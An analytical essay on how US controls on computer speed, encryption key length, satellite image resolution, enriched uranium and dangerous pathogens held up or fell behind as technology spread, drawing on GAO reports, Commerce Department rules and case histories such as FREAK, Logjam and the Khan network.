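Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this impractical, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them through many dealers. In January 1985, the Commerce Department stopped requiring approval for the first ones, including the IBM PC-XT. It still controlled the fastest machines, which came mainly from American and Japanese companies. The American and Japanese governments at first listed about ten of these computers by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments.

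MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula takes the number of operations each part of a processor can perform per second, adjusts it for how many bits the part handles at a time, and combines the results. An exporter could calculate a machine's MTOPS from its design, without running it. But officials could not tell from the figure how fast the machine would run a particular program, such as a simulation of a nuclear explosion.

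In January 1996 the Commerce Department added country tiers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put every country in the world into one of four:

- Tier 1 included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, which could buy computers of any speed.
- Tier 2 included South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America. Exporters needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
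- Tier 3 included China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the Middle East. The limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers or anyone working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.
- Tier 4 consisted of seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea. They could buy almost nothing.

Because Tier 3 had two limits, exporters had to decide whether a Chinese or Russian customer was civilian or military, sometimes without information that only the US government had. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, found that computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Exporters had also sent computers to China and Russia without a licence, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded by requiring exporters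 to tell the Commerce Department about every planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to object.

### How fast the limits rose

The government raised the limits five times in the next six years. The figures below come from *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of the Commerce Department's annual report on export controls, and from department notices including *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (March and October 2000), and a 2002 notice in the Federal Register.

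| Rule published | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None (merged with Tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | None | 190,000 | 190,000 |

If a limit rises from L₁ to L₂ in t months, its doubling time is

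T = t × ln 2 / ln(L₂/L₁).

The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 190,000 in 74 months, which gives

T = 74 × 0.693 / ln(27.1) ≈ 15.5 months.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes a nearly thousandfold increase in the limit over the eight years from 1993, or a doubling about every ten months. This overstates the pace, because the starting limit of 195 MTOPS was already two years old and badly outdated in 1993. Counting from June 1991, when the American and Japanese governments agreed on that limit, gives a doubling every 13 months.

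Individual processors improved more slowly than the export limit rose. Hennessy and Patterson, in their standard textbook on computer design, estimate that microprocessor performance grew by about 52% a year from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, doubling every 20 months. At that rate, processors would have become about 13 times faster between January 1996 and March 2002, while the limit rose 27-fold. The limit rose faster partly because it applied to whole machines, and manufacturers were putting more processors into each one. The government also based its last limit on a machine that most companies had not yet built.

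By then the measure itself was out of date. Operations on short numbers inflated a machine's MTOPS rating, although serious scientific work mostly needs long ones. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP, which counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long:

APP = Σ wᵢ × nᵢ × fᵢ.

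For each processor i, n is the number of such calculations it can do per clock cycle and f is the number of cycles per second. The weight w is 0.9 for a vector processor, which performs the same calculation on many numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted calculations per second.

An ordinary processor that does four calculations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second has an APP of 4 × 2.5 billion × 0.3 = 3 billion, or 0.003 weighted teraflops. The 2006 limit was 0.75, so a buyer in a Tier 3 country could get a machine with 250 such processors without a licence. A machine built from equally fast vector processors would reach the limit with about 83. The Commerce Department wanted this difference because it considered vector machines and other custom-built systems the most important for national security.

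The new limit rose too, to 8 weighted teraflops in 2014, 29 in 2018 and 70 by the early 2020s. From 2006 to 2018 it doubled about every 28 months, much more slowly than the MTOPS limit had.

### A test for whether a limit can work

Goodman and colleagues based their study on three premises that they thought had held during the Cold War. The first was that some problems of great importance to national security require a very fast computer. The second was that some hostile countries have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems. The third was that something about the fastest machines, such as their size or the small number sold, lets governments control where they go. An export limit is justified only if the first two premises hold, and governments can enforce it only if the third does.

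These premises can be turned into a range. Let U be the speed of the most powerful computer that governments cannot control, and F the speed of the best one that hostile countries already have. Each dangerous use also needs some minimum speed. If R is the lowest of these minimum speeds that is still above both U and F, a limit L works when

max(U, F) ≤ L < R.

If L is below U or F, the government is trying to restrict machines that buyers can get anyway. If L is at R or above, an exporter can sell a machine that makes a dangerous use possible. If every dangerous use needs less speed than U, no value of L works.

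In mid-1995 the study put the lower end of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of weapons research and design tasks needed about 7,000 MTOPS or more, so an export limit just under that level would have restricted them. Another group needed about 10,000 or more and included detailed military weather forecasts, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles.

But the range was closing. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower end to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The first group of uses would then be beyond any control within about two years, and the second soon afterwards. The minimum speed needed for a given task also tends to fall as programmers find better methods. New tasks that needed faster machines could reopen the range, but Goodman and colleagues suspected that by 2000 most military uses would run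 on computers nobody could control.

The January 1996 limits closely followed these figures. The civilian limit for Tier 3 was 7,000, where the first group of uses began, and the limit for Tier 2 was 10,000, where the next group began. The 2,000 limit for military buyers is harder to explain, because the study had described machines more than twice that fast as uncontrollable. Officials could not tell GAO how they had chosen that limit.

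GAO doubted the study's central claim. Goodman and colleagues used six factors to judge how controllable a computer was, including how many machines the company had sold, how large they were and how easily a buyer could upgrade them. They assumed that a computer became uncontrollable after about two years on the market, partly because the maker often lost track of machines that customers replaced. But they did not calculate the cost of tracking machines, and said it might become difficult at anywhere from 200 units to several thousand. GAO also found that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because American subsidiaries dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

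This objection weakens the numbers more than the test. A computer may be impossible to control even if all its makers are American, because a buyer can resell it or a dealer can ship it to a false address. But nobody had collected much evidence of how often that happened. The study also did not assess what hostile countries could do with fast computers, although the government had asked it to. Its lead author told GAO that the US government did not gather the necessary data systematically.

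A 1998 follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. High-performance computers had many important military uses, but it had become difficult to find one that a hostile country would pursue and that an enforceable limit on computing power would seriously slow.

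### How clusters and ordinary machines defeated the limits

The limits applied to individual machines, so a buyer could get around them by purchasing many ordinary computers below the limit and connecting them in a cluster to work on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached speeds of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 limit the government had just set for Tier 3. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

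A cluster is a poorer substitute for a fast computer than its speed rating suggests. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that building a cluster was easier than running it. Without a manufacturer's software, its operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data around by hand. The computers in a cluster also exchange data more slowly than processors inside one machine. This greatly hinders simulations of the air around an aircraft, because each part of the calculation repeatedly depends on results from the others. It has little effect on trying out millions of encryption keys, since each computer can work alone.

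The administration disagreed about what clusters meant for the export limit. In 2002 the State Department said that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control effectively. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster's capabilities were not comparable to those of a single fast machine. If Defense was right, raising the limit because of clusters gave hostile countries capabilities they could not build themselves. Even so, clusters had made the limit much less effective, because a country that could not buy a fast machine could still do some of the same work.

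By the early 1990s, ordinary computers were also exceeding the limits. Some makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines engineers used, had to follow rules written for supercomputers. When President Clinton visited the workstation company Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's products now exceeded it.

By 2002, servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors were rated at nearly 190,000 MTOPS, which works out at roughly 6,000 or more per processor. A single mass-produced chip was therefore close to the speed at which a whole computer had needed a licence for a civilian buyer in China six years earlier. The limit for Tier 4 was still 6 MTOPS, about a thousandth of that chip's speed. This limit was absurd as a measure of danger, but it makes more sense as a trade embargo, which is meant to deny a country even harmless goods.

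### What GAO found missing

From 1998 the law required the president to justify each increase in the Tier 3 limit to Congress. He had to report how widely foreign suppliers offered computers between the old and new limits, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found the justifications inadequate in 2000. *Export Controls* (2001) reached the same conclusion about the next increase, and GAO did so again for the rise to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) also found the justification for the new formula and limit inadequate.

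GAO's 2002 report shows how the administration decided to raise the export limit. In August 2001 a coalition of computer companies asked for a higher limit. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and the president's justification named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was producing one. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans at all because they saw no software or customers for such powerful machines.

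The Commerce Department could have tested the industry's prediction with a foreign availability assessment, which checks whether buyers can get enough comparable items from non-American suppliers, but it told GAO that it lacked the resources. Later American rules for satellite images automatically lower an item's tier when others offer a comparable one. Computers had no such rule, so the government acted on what the exporters told it.

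The old limit was not costing those exporters much. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for sales to China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. The companies were thinking about future sales, and the limit could have cost them far more once the servers became common. That was a reason to prepare an increase, but the administration could have waited to introduce it until the machines were on sale.

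The administration's account of the security risk was even weaker. It argued that fast computers were of little use to countries without experience in using them, but did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. Defense Department data showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the American military's computing needs. In 2001 the Energy Department had concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and the administration's view of what it could control, not on military uses.

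The 98% figure alone does not show how much more the increase allowed, because the old limit of 85,000 may already have allowed most of the same work. But GAO's broader criticism is sound. Under the Goodman test, a government has to know both the speed it can no longer control and the speed that dangerous uses require, and the administration looked only at the first. Even if a higher limit was unavoidable, it could still allow exports of computers fast enough for dangerous uses, and the country would then need some other protection. GAO had recommended in 2000 that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures were needed, but by 2002 the department could show no plans for doing so.

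The United States had raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls, stayed at 28,000. According to the 2002 report, State Department officials worried that this would make later agreements harder, but that fear did not come true, at least for computers. The members agreed on 190,000 that December, and the United States adopted the change in its own rules a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

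### What the computer controls achieved

Goodman and colleagues found few cases during the Cold War in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a fast Western computer, and they called the export limits "effective beyond reasonable expectations". Conditions then were unusually favourable for enforcement. Officials could follow each supercomputer to its destination because the machines cost tens of millions of dollars each and only a handful of companies made them.

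The Commerce Department still defended the controls in its 2002 report, saying they worked alongside those of America's allies to deny fast computers to countries that might use them to develop weapons of mass destruction. Enforcement was not a particular concern for the most advanced models, because few companies made them and supplies were small. The department admitted that enforcement was difficult for slower, mass-market machines. Its account fits the rest of the evidence fairly well, though it was judging its own work.

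Officials knew less about what happened to computers after delivery. American inspectors were supposed to visit buyers in Tier 3 countries, but an inspection could confirm only a machine's location, not its use. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that China decided when the visits took place, and more than 700 checks were outstanding. In 1998, government agencies had given GAO no evidence that a hostile country had secretly upgraded an American computer past the limit, but this is only mildly reassuring given how few inspections there were.

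Goodman and colleagues also saw delay alone as a benefit to the United States, because potential adversaries have to spend more money, effort and time to get the same technology. A country that had to run its own cluster in 2000 bore some of this burden, but nobody measured how much it slowed any weapons programme.

### Encryption limits measured in bits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. The American government limited the length of keys in exported products so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign messages. A company could obey the limit on computers by selling some customers a slower machine, but to obey the limit on encryption it had to deliberately weaken its product.

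The State Department controlled encryption as a munition until 1996. In 1992 the software industry made a deal with the NSA that let companies easily export two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with 40-bit keys. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which was more sympathetic to exporters. Companies could then sell 56-bit products abroad if they promised to add "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a customer's key, by the end of 1998. Few customers wanted encryption if a foreign government might have the key. From about the start of 1999 the government allowed 56-bit exports without key recovery, and in January 2000 it began to allow exports of most commercial products with keys of any length after a one-time review.

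In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how little protection 56-bit keys gave. It built a machine for less than $250,000 to break DES, the government's standard cipher since the 1970s. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. The table shows how long a complete search would take at that speed, assuming the machine could test keys for other ciphers equally fast.

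| Key length | When companies could export it | Possible keys | Complete search at 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | From 1992, in approved ciphers | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | From about 1999 without key recovery | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | From 2000, after a review | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

The government made 56-bit encryption freely exportable a few months after a private group had shown that it could be broken. The change came too late to help anyone protecting a secret worth $250,000 or more. Faster computers had gradually made the shorter keys useless, but after the jump to 128 bits, no foreseeable increase in speed would let the NSA search through every key.

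### Foreign products and published code

Foreign buyers could get strong encryption from suppliers outside the United States. In June 1999, researchers led by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers that American companies could not freely export. This form of erosion, called outside supply, gave American companies their best argument against the export limits, because the limits drove customers to competitors in Britain, Germany and Canada without keeping encryption from anyone determined to have it.

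Although stronger products were available, most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and most of that software was American. Netscape offered its web browser in an American edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. The American edition was so inconvenient to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the international one. The export limits therefore weakened ordinary people's security, while a spy or drug trafficker could choose one of the 167 stronger products.

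Encryption could also leave the country as printed text. In 1994, the State Department allowed Phil Karn, an engineer, to export a book on cryptography but not a disk containing the code printed in it. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a free program with strong encryption, had spread over the internet in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for illegal export but dropped the case in 1996. The next year, supporters printed PGP's source code as a set of books and legally shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

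Two academics argued in court that publishing code was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish a cipher he had written as a graduate student, won in a federal district court and then before three judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court in May 1999. The judges held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the hearing. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website, lost at first, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code and sent his case back to the lower court.

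Neither case produced a final ruling on whether the government may restrict the export of code, but the cases made the old rules risky to defend. The January 2000 rules let anyone publish encryption source code on the internet after notifying the government, which removed most of what Bernstein and Junger had objected to.

When the National Research Council reviewed encryption policy for Congress in 1996, defenders of the controls could point to real results. They argued that much of the foreign traffic that intelligence agencies intercepted was still unencrypted, and that American products had such a large market share that restricting them slowed the spread of encryption everywhere. The experience with Netscape's browser supports them. Outsiders cannot check how much useful intelligence resulted, and some of the traffic would have stayed unencrypted anyway, because few people in the early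 1990s bothered to encrypt anything.

### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

Computers built to satisfy old export limits on speed soon became obsolete and their owners replaced them, but weakened encryption lasted much longer. Servers and browsers had to use the same cipher to communicate, so programmers kept support for the "export-grade" ciphers of the 1990s in case the other program had nothing better. Hardly anyone needed these ciphers after 2000, but many programs still contained them fifteen years later.

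In March 2015 researchers from Inria in France, Microsoft and other institutions revealed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could change the browser's opening message so that it asked the website for an export-grade key. A website that still supported such keys would send a 512-bit one, the old export limit for RSA encryption, which needs much longer keys than DES. Because of a programming error, several major browsers accepted this key although they had never asked for it. The attacker could then break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power, and read or alter the traffic. Many servers kept the same export key for long periods, so breaking it once could expose many visitors.

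When the researchers announced the flaw, more than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's public website.

Two months later an overlapping group of researchers announced Logjam, an attack on Diffie–Hellman, a different way of agreeing on a key. This time the fault was in the design of the protocol, so even a correctly programmed browser could be vulnerable. About 8% of the million most popular websites still accepted the export-grade version, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for one such prime, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute.

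The export limits therefore harmed people they were never meant to restrict, including Americans, who had always been allowed to use the strongest encryption. Browser makers fixed the flaws in 2015 by rejecting the short keys that their predecessors had supported to get permission to sell abroad.

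## Satellite images, nuclear material, pathogens and drugs: lines that adjusted or held

Unlike the export limits on computers and encryption, some classifications have lasted for decades while the technology spread. Whether a classification lasts depends a good deal on what it controls and on whether the supply has a choke point, a step so few people can carry out that a government can watch them all. It also depends on who can revise the classification and how much harm a mistake can do.

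### Resolution limits on satellite images

American companies need a Commerce Department licence to photograph the earth from orbit. The department used to limit how sharp the images could be, measured by ground sample distance, the width of the patch of ground that one pixel covers. If an object has area A and the ground sample distance is g, the object fills about

n = A/g²

pixels. A car with an area of 8 square metres fills 2 pixels at 2 metres, 32 at half a metre and 128 at a quarter of a metre.

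According to Rowberg's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (2002), a 1992 law and a 1994 presidential directive let companies launch satellites with a resolution of 1 metre or finer. In December 2000 Space Imaging received a licence for half-metre images, the company announced in *Leading Provider of Visual Earth Information Poised to be the World’s Only* (SpaceNews).

In 2014, the US resolution limit for commercial satellite images was still half a metre. SpacePolicyOnline's *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery* explains that a company with a sharper satellite had to degrade its images before selling them. DigitalGlobe had asked for a finer limit in May 2013, citing the high-resolution satellites that foreign governments planned to launch. Such requests normally took 120 days, according to Spaceflight Now, but this one took about 13 months. Via Satellite's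 *US Department of Commerce Eases Restrictions for DigitalGlobe Imagery Offering* (2014) reported that the Commerce Department then allowed images at a quarter of a metre, starting six months after DigitalGlobe's next satellite became operational.

A 1996 law set a separate limit for images of Israel, barring American companies from selling any that are more detailed than those available from commercial sources. Brothers (2020), in a government briefing, dates the resulting limit of 2 metres to 1998. The Department of Commerce (2018) kept the limit after a review, finding that sharper foreign images were not "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities". In July 2020 the department found that foreign companies were selling images at 0.4 metres and changed the limit to match, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*.

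Foreign satellites probably did not become five times sharper in 21 months. The 2-metre limit had probably been out of date for years, or officials had started to apply the test less strictly. A limit tied by rule to foreign supply can still fall behind it, because somebody has to check the market and declare that it has changed. The department now invites the public to send evidence of sharper foreign images, according to its *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020).

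### Satellite tiers that follow foreign supply

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department agency that licenses these satellites, overhauled its approach in 2020 for reasons set out in its *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). In 2006 there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 others. American companies could not sell images finer than half a metre from radar satellites, which can see through cloud, while foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. Lowering the American limit to 0.24 metres would have let American companies match their competitors but not surpass them, and it would have given foreign companies a reason to sell even finer images.

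NOAA first proposed to sort satellites by their risk to national security. Companies objected that the criteria were so cautious that almost every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. The final rule instead sorts satellites by who else offers comparable data.

| Tier | Who else offers comparable data | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supplier outside American licensing, usually a foreign one | The minimum that the law requires |
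| 2 | Only other American licensees | Tier 1 conditions, temporary shutdown orders, and consent from the owner before taking detailed pictures of another satellite |
| 3 | Nobody | Tier 2 conditions, plus temporary restrictions written for that satellite |

The government can order companies in Tiers 2 and 3 to stop collecting or selling certain images during a crisis, a power known as shutter control. It gave up this power over Tier 1 because buyers could get the same images abroad. Tier 1 may therefore include very dangerous satellites. Tiers are assigned by whether an American restriction could work, so outside supply, which counts as erosion in other systems, is the criterion here.

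Much depends on how the rule defines "available". *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (eCFR, 2020) currently requires that someone other than a government can obtain the data readily and consistently, and that a buyer can use it as a market substitute. NOAA left India's Cartosat-3 satellite, which takes pictures at 0.25 metres, off its list of foreign benchmarks because access to the data was "very constrained". The sharpest ordinary black-and-white images on the list in NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023) came from France's Pléiades Neo satellites and one of China's Jilin-1 systems, at 0.30 metres.

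That document counts 74 licences in Tier 1, one in Tier 2 and 22 in Tier 3. The nearly empty middle tier suggests that by the time a second American company has a capability, a foreign one usually does too. It is also awkward for NOAA, because a later Office of Space Commerce briefing, *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024), lists "maximize the number of 'Tier 2' licenses" among the informal measures of success from 2020.

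### Restrictions with an expiry date

A temporary restriction in Tier 3 initially lasts at most one year from when the government can first evaluate the satellite's data. Officials can extend it twice, by a year each time. Extending it beyond three years requires a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State. NOAA wanted the military to use this time to adapt, for instance by learning to hide what the new satellite could see.

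The rule also requires the Commerce Department to check that the risk is specific and compelling, that the restriction would work, and that no milder measure would be enough. This test is weaker than it looks because Commerce must accept the findings of Defense and State on all of these points. The expiry date puts more pressure on those two departments than the test does, because a restriction lapses unless they act to keep it.

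The first restrictions expired on 19 July 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them. The 39 included every temporary restriction on one common type of radar, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. Global restrictions on certain imaging modes shrank to less than 1% of the earth's surface. The Secretary of Defense kept a small number of restrictions and must justify them again each year.

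A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Defense Department had not made a compelling case for the others, and called this "a healthy process". NOAA didn't publish a detailed list of the restrictions it had lifted, so outsiders could not judge whether they were the right ones. Its 2024 briefing still listed the rule's effects on industry and national security as open questions.

NOAA is supposed to update its thresholds at least quarterly, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization*. But it can move an existing satellite on its own initiative only to a less restricted tier. An American satellite would therefore stay in its current tier even if its foreign competitor went bankrupt.

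### The war with Iran

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the US government restricted images without using the tiers. In early April, Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) reported that the government had issued no direct orders but that officials had quietly urged companies to limit what they published. The imaging company Planet Labs had already imposed a 14-day delay on images of the region, which it called an independent decision. On 4 April it told customers that the government had asked all satellite companies to withhold such images indefinitely (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Its competitor Vantor said the government had not contacted it, though it had its own limits in place.

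A request like this can cover a Tier 1 satellite, even though the rule exempts those satellites from shutdown orders. Planet and Vantor have a reason to cooperate because they have contracts with American intelligence agencies. Foreign suppliers don't have that reason, and Europe's Airbus kept supplying pictures of the damage while the Chinese company MizarVision posted images of American forces.

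Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, while journalists lost one of their few ways to see what was happening in Iran. The restriction may still have denied Iran more frequent images, since a supplier with more satellites can photograph the same base more often. Planet had restored its service by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

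Licensing is an effective control on satellite images only where American companies lead. A study described in Defense Daily's *CSIS Report Notes Chinese ‘Commercial’ Remote Sensing Leads in Some Areas* found Chinese companies ahead in several kinds of imaging. Limits that are too loose can expose troops, while limits that are too strict reduce American companies' sales and keep information from the public.

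### The 20% line for enriched uranium

In natural uranium, about 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3–5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. International rules treat uranium at 20% or more as highly enriched. American officials were already using this line in the 1950s to limit the fuel they exported for research reactors.

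The line for enriched uranium is based partly on physics. A bare sphere of uranium enriched to 90% must weigh roughly 50 kilograms to sustain an explosive chain reaction. At 20% it must weigh several hundred kilograms, and below about 5% no amount of metal is enough. These masses stay the same even as more people learn to build centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that separate the two kinds of uranium. The computer limits had no such fixed basis, because the speed needed for a weapons calculation kept falling.

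Yet a country that has reached 20% has already done most of the work. Engineers measure the work in separative work units, or SWU:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)].

P, W and F are the masses, in kilograms, of the product, the waste and the natural uranium fed in, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. The table shows the work needed to produce that amount at three levels of enrichment, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

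| Enrichment of the product | Work needed | Share of the work for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,600 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 4,790 SWU | 89% |
| 90% | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

A plant that does 5,000 SWU a year would need about 13 months to enrich natural uranium to 90%. Starting from uranium already enriched to 20%, it would need about six weeks, ignoring losses.

The 20% line has lasted anyway because it controls a material that inspectors can weigh and test. Few countries can enrich uranium, since the plants are expensive. Many agreements also use the same number. Under the 1980 convention on protecting nuclear material, for example, uranium enriched to 20% or more gets the strictest protection once it contains 5 kilograms of uranium-235, while uranium below 20% does not get it in any quantity. The member governments would have to agree to change the line, and each has reactors and contracts that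 depend on it.

A limit this hard to change can stay in place after the reasons for it no longer hold. Several companies are designing reactors that use uranium fuel enriched to just below 20%, in much larger quantities than research reactors need. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that several hundred kilograms to a tonne of such fuel could make a practical bomb, and suggested a limit of 10% to 12%. Such a bomb would be awkward to put on a missile, but a truck could carry it. If they are right, the 20% limit was safe mainly because nobody used to keep that much of the material in one place. Lowering the limit would raise costs for the reactor companies, but keeping it risks letting someone gather enough material for a bomb that could destroy a city.

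### What the Khan network could sell

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them to make enriched uranium for bombs. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It ordered parts from ordinary engineering workshops, including a factory in Malaysia, and individually they often looked like components for another industry.

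A centrifuge design costs almost nothing to copy, so the restrictions on this knowledge failed much as the limits on encryption code did. But the network that supplied Libya could sell drawings and components far more easily than the skill to run thousands of fragile machines together. Libya ordered about 10,000 centrifuges and received a bomb design as well, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying thousands of parts there.

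Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all managed it. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, three times the 20% line. Everyone could see that Iran had crossed the line because inspectors had measured the material. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, the inspectors lost track of the stock. The line works very well as a warning while inspectors have access, but it can't stop a government that is willing to be seen crossing it.

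### The select agent list

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Congress responded the next year with controls on shipments of dangerous pathogens, and in 2002 it extended them to possession. Laboratories must now register before holding anything on the select agent list, which has more than 60 entries, including anthrax, Ebola and the toxin ricin. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, need further security.

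The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture maintain the list and must review it at least every two years. For human diseases, the law requires officials to consider how badly a pathogen harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. A better vaccine can therefore justify removing a pathogen from the list even if the pathogen has not changed.

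Officials have both added agents to the list and removed them. They added the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, just after scientists reconstructed it. In 2021 they added certain laboratory-made combinations of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19, but they have never listed the COVID-19 virus itself, which was already widespread by then. In January 2025 they removed the virus that causes African horse sickness and three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock and wild animals. The departments can act quickly in an emergency, but these removals, part of a review held every two years, came nearly five years after the request for comments in March 2020.

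Listing a pathogen unnecessarily can be expensive. Dias and colleagues reported in 2010 that each published paper on anthrax or Ebola took roughly two to five times as much grant money after the new laws. Some of that increase probably came from the extra funding that followed the 2001 anthrax letters, which paid for new buildings as well as papers. Leaving a dangerous pathogen off the list could contribute to an epidemic, so officials have good reason to accept a fair amount of waste.

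Pathogen rules control access at the laboratories that hold living samples. This control is incomplete because many of these organisms also occur in nature and in foreign collections. Chemical synthesis has also made it possible to produce a virus without obtaining a sample. Around 2017, a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments it had ordered commercially for about $100,000.

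### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and refuse suspicious customers, which moves the point of control from the laboratory to the supplier. In guidance issued in 2010, the US government asked companies to screen double-stranded DNA in stretches of 200 base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code.

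A customer can get around a length limit by ordering short pieces and joining them. If a gene has G letters, each piece has ℓ letters, and neighbouring pieces overlap by o letters, the customer needs

n = (G − o)/(ℓ − o)

pieces, rounded up. For a gene of 1,500 letters and an overlap of 20, nine pieces of 199 letters are enough. If companies screened everything from 50 letters upwards, the customer would need 52 pieces of 49 letters. Joining 52 pieces correctly is harder, though better assembly methods keep making it easier.

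In 2023 guidance, officials therefore planned to shorten the screened length to 50 letters by October 2026 and extended screening to single-stranded DNA and RNA. They tightened the line because customers had become more capable, though they had relaxed the computer limits in the same situation. They could tighten it because the supply still came from a limited number of companies.

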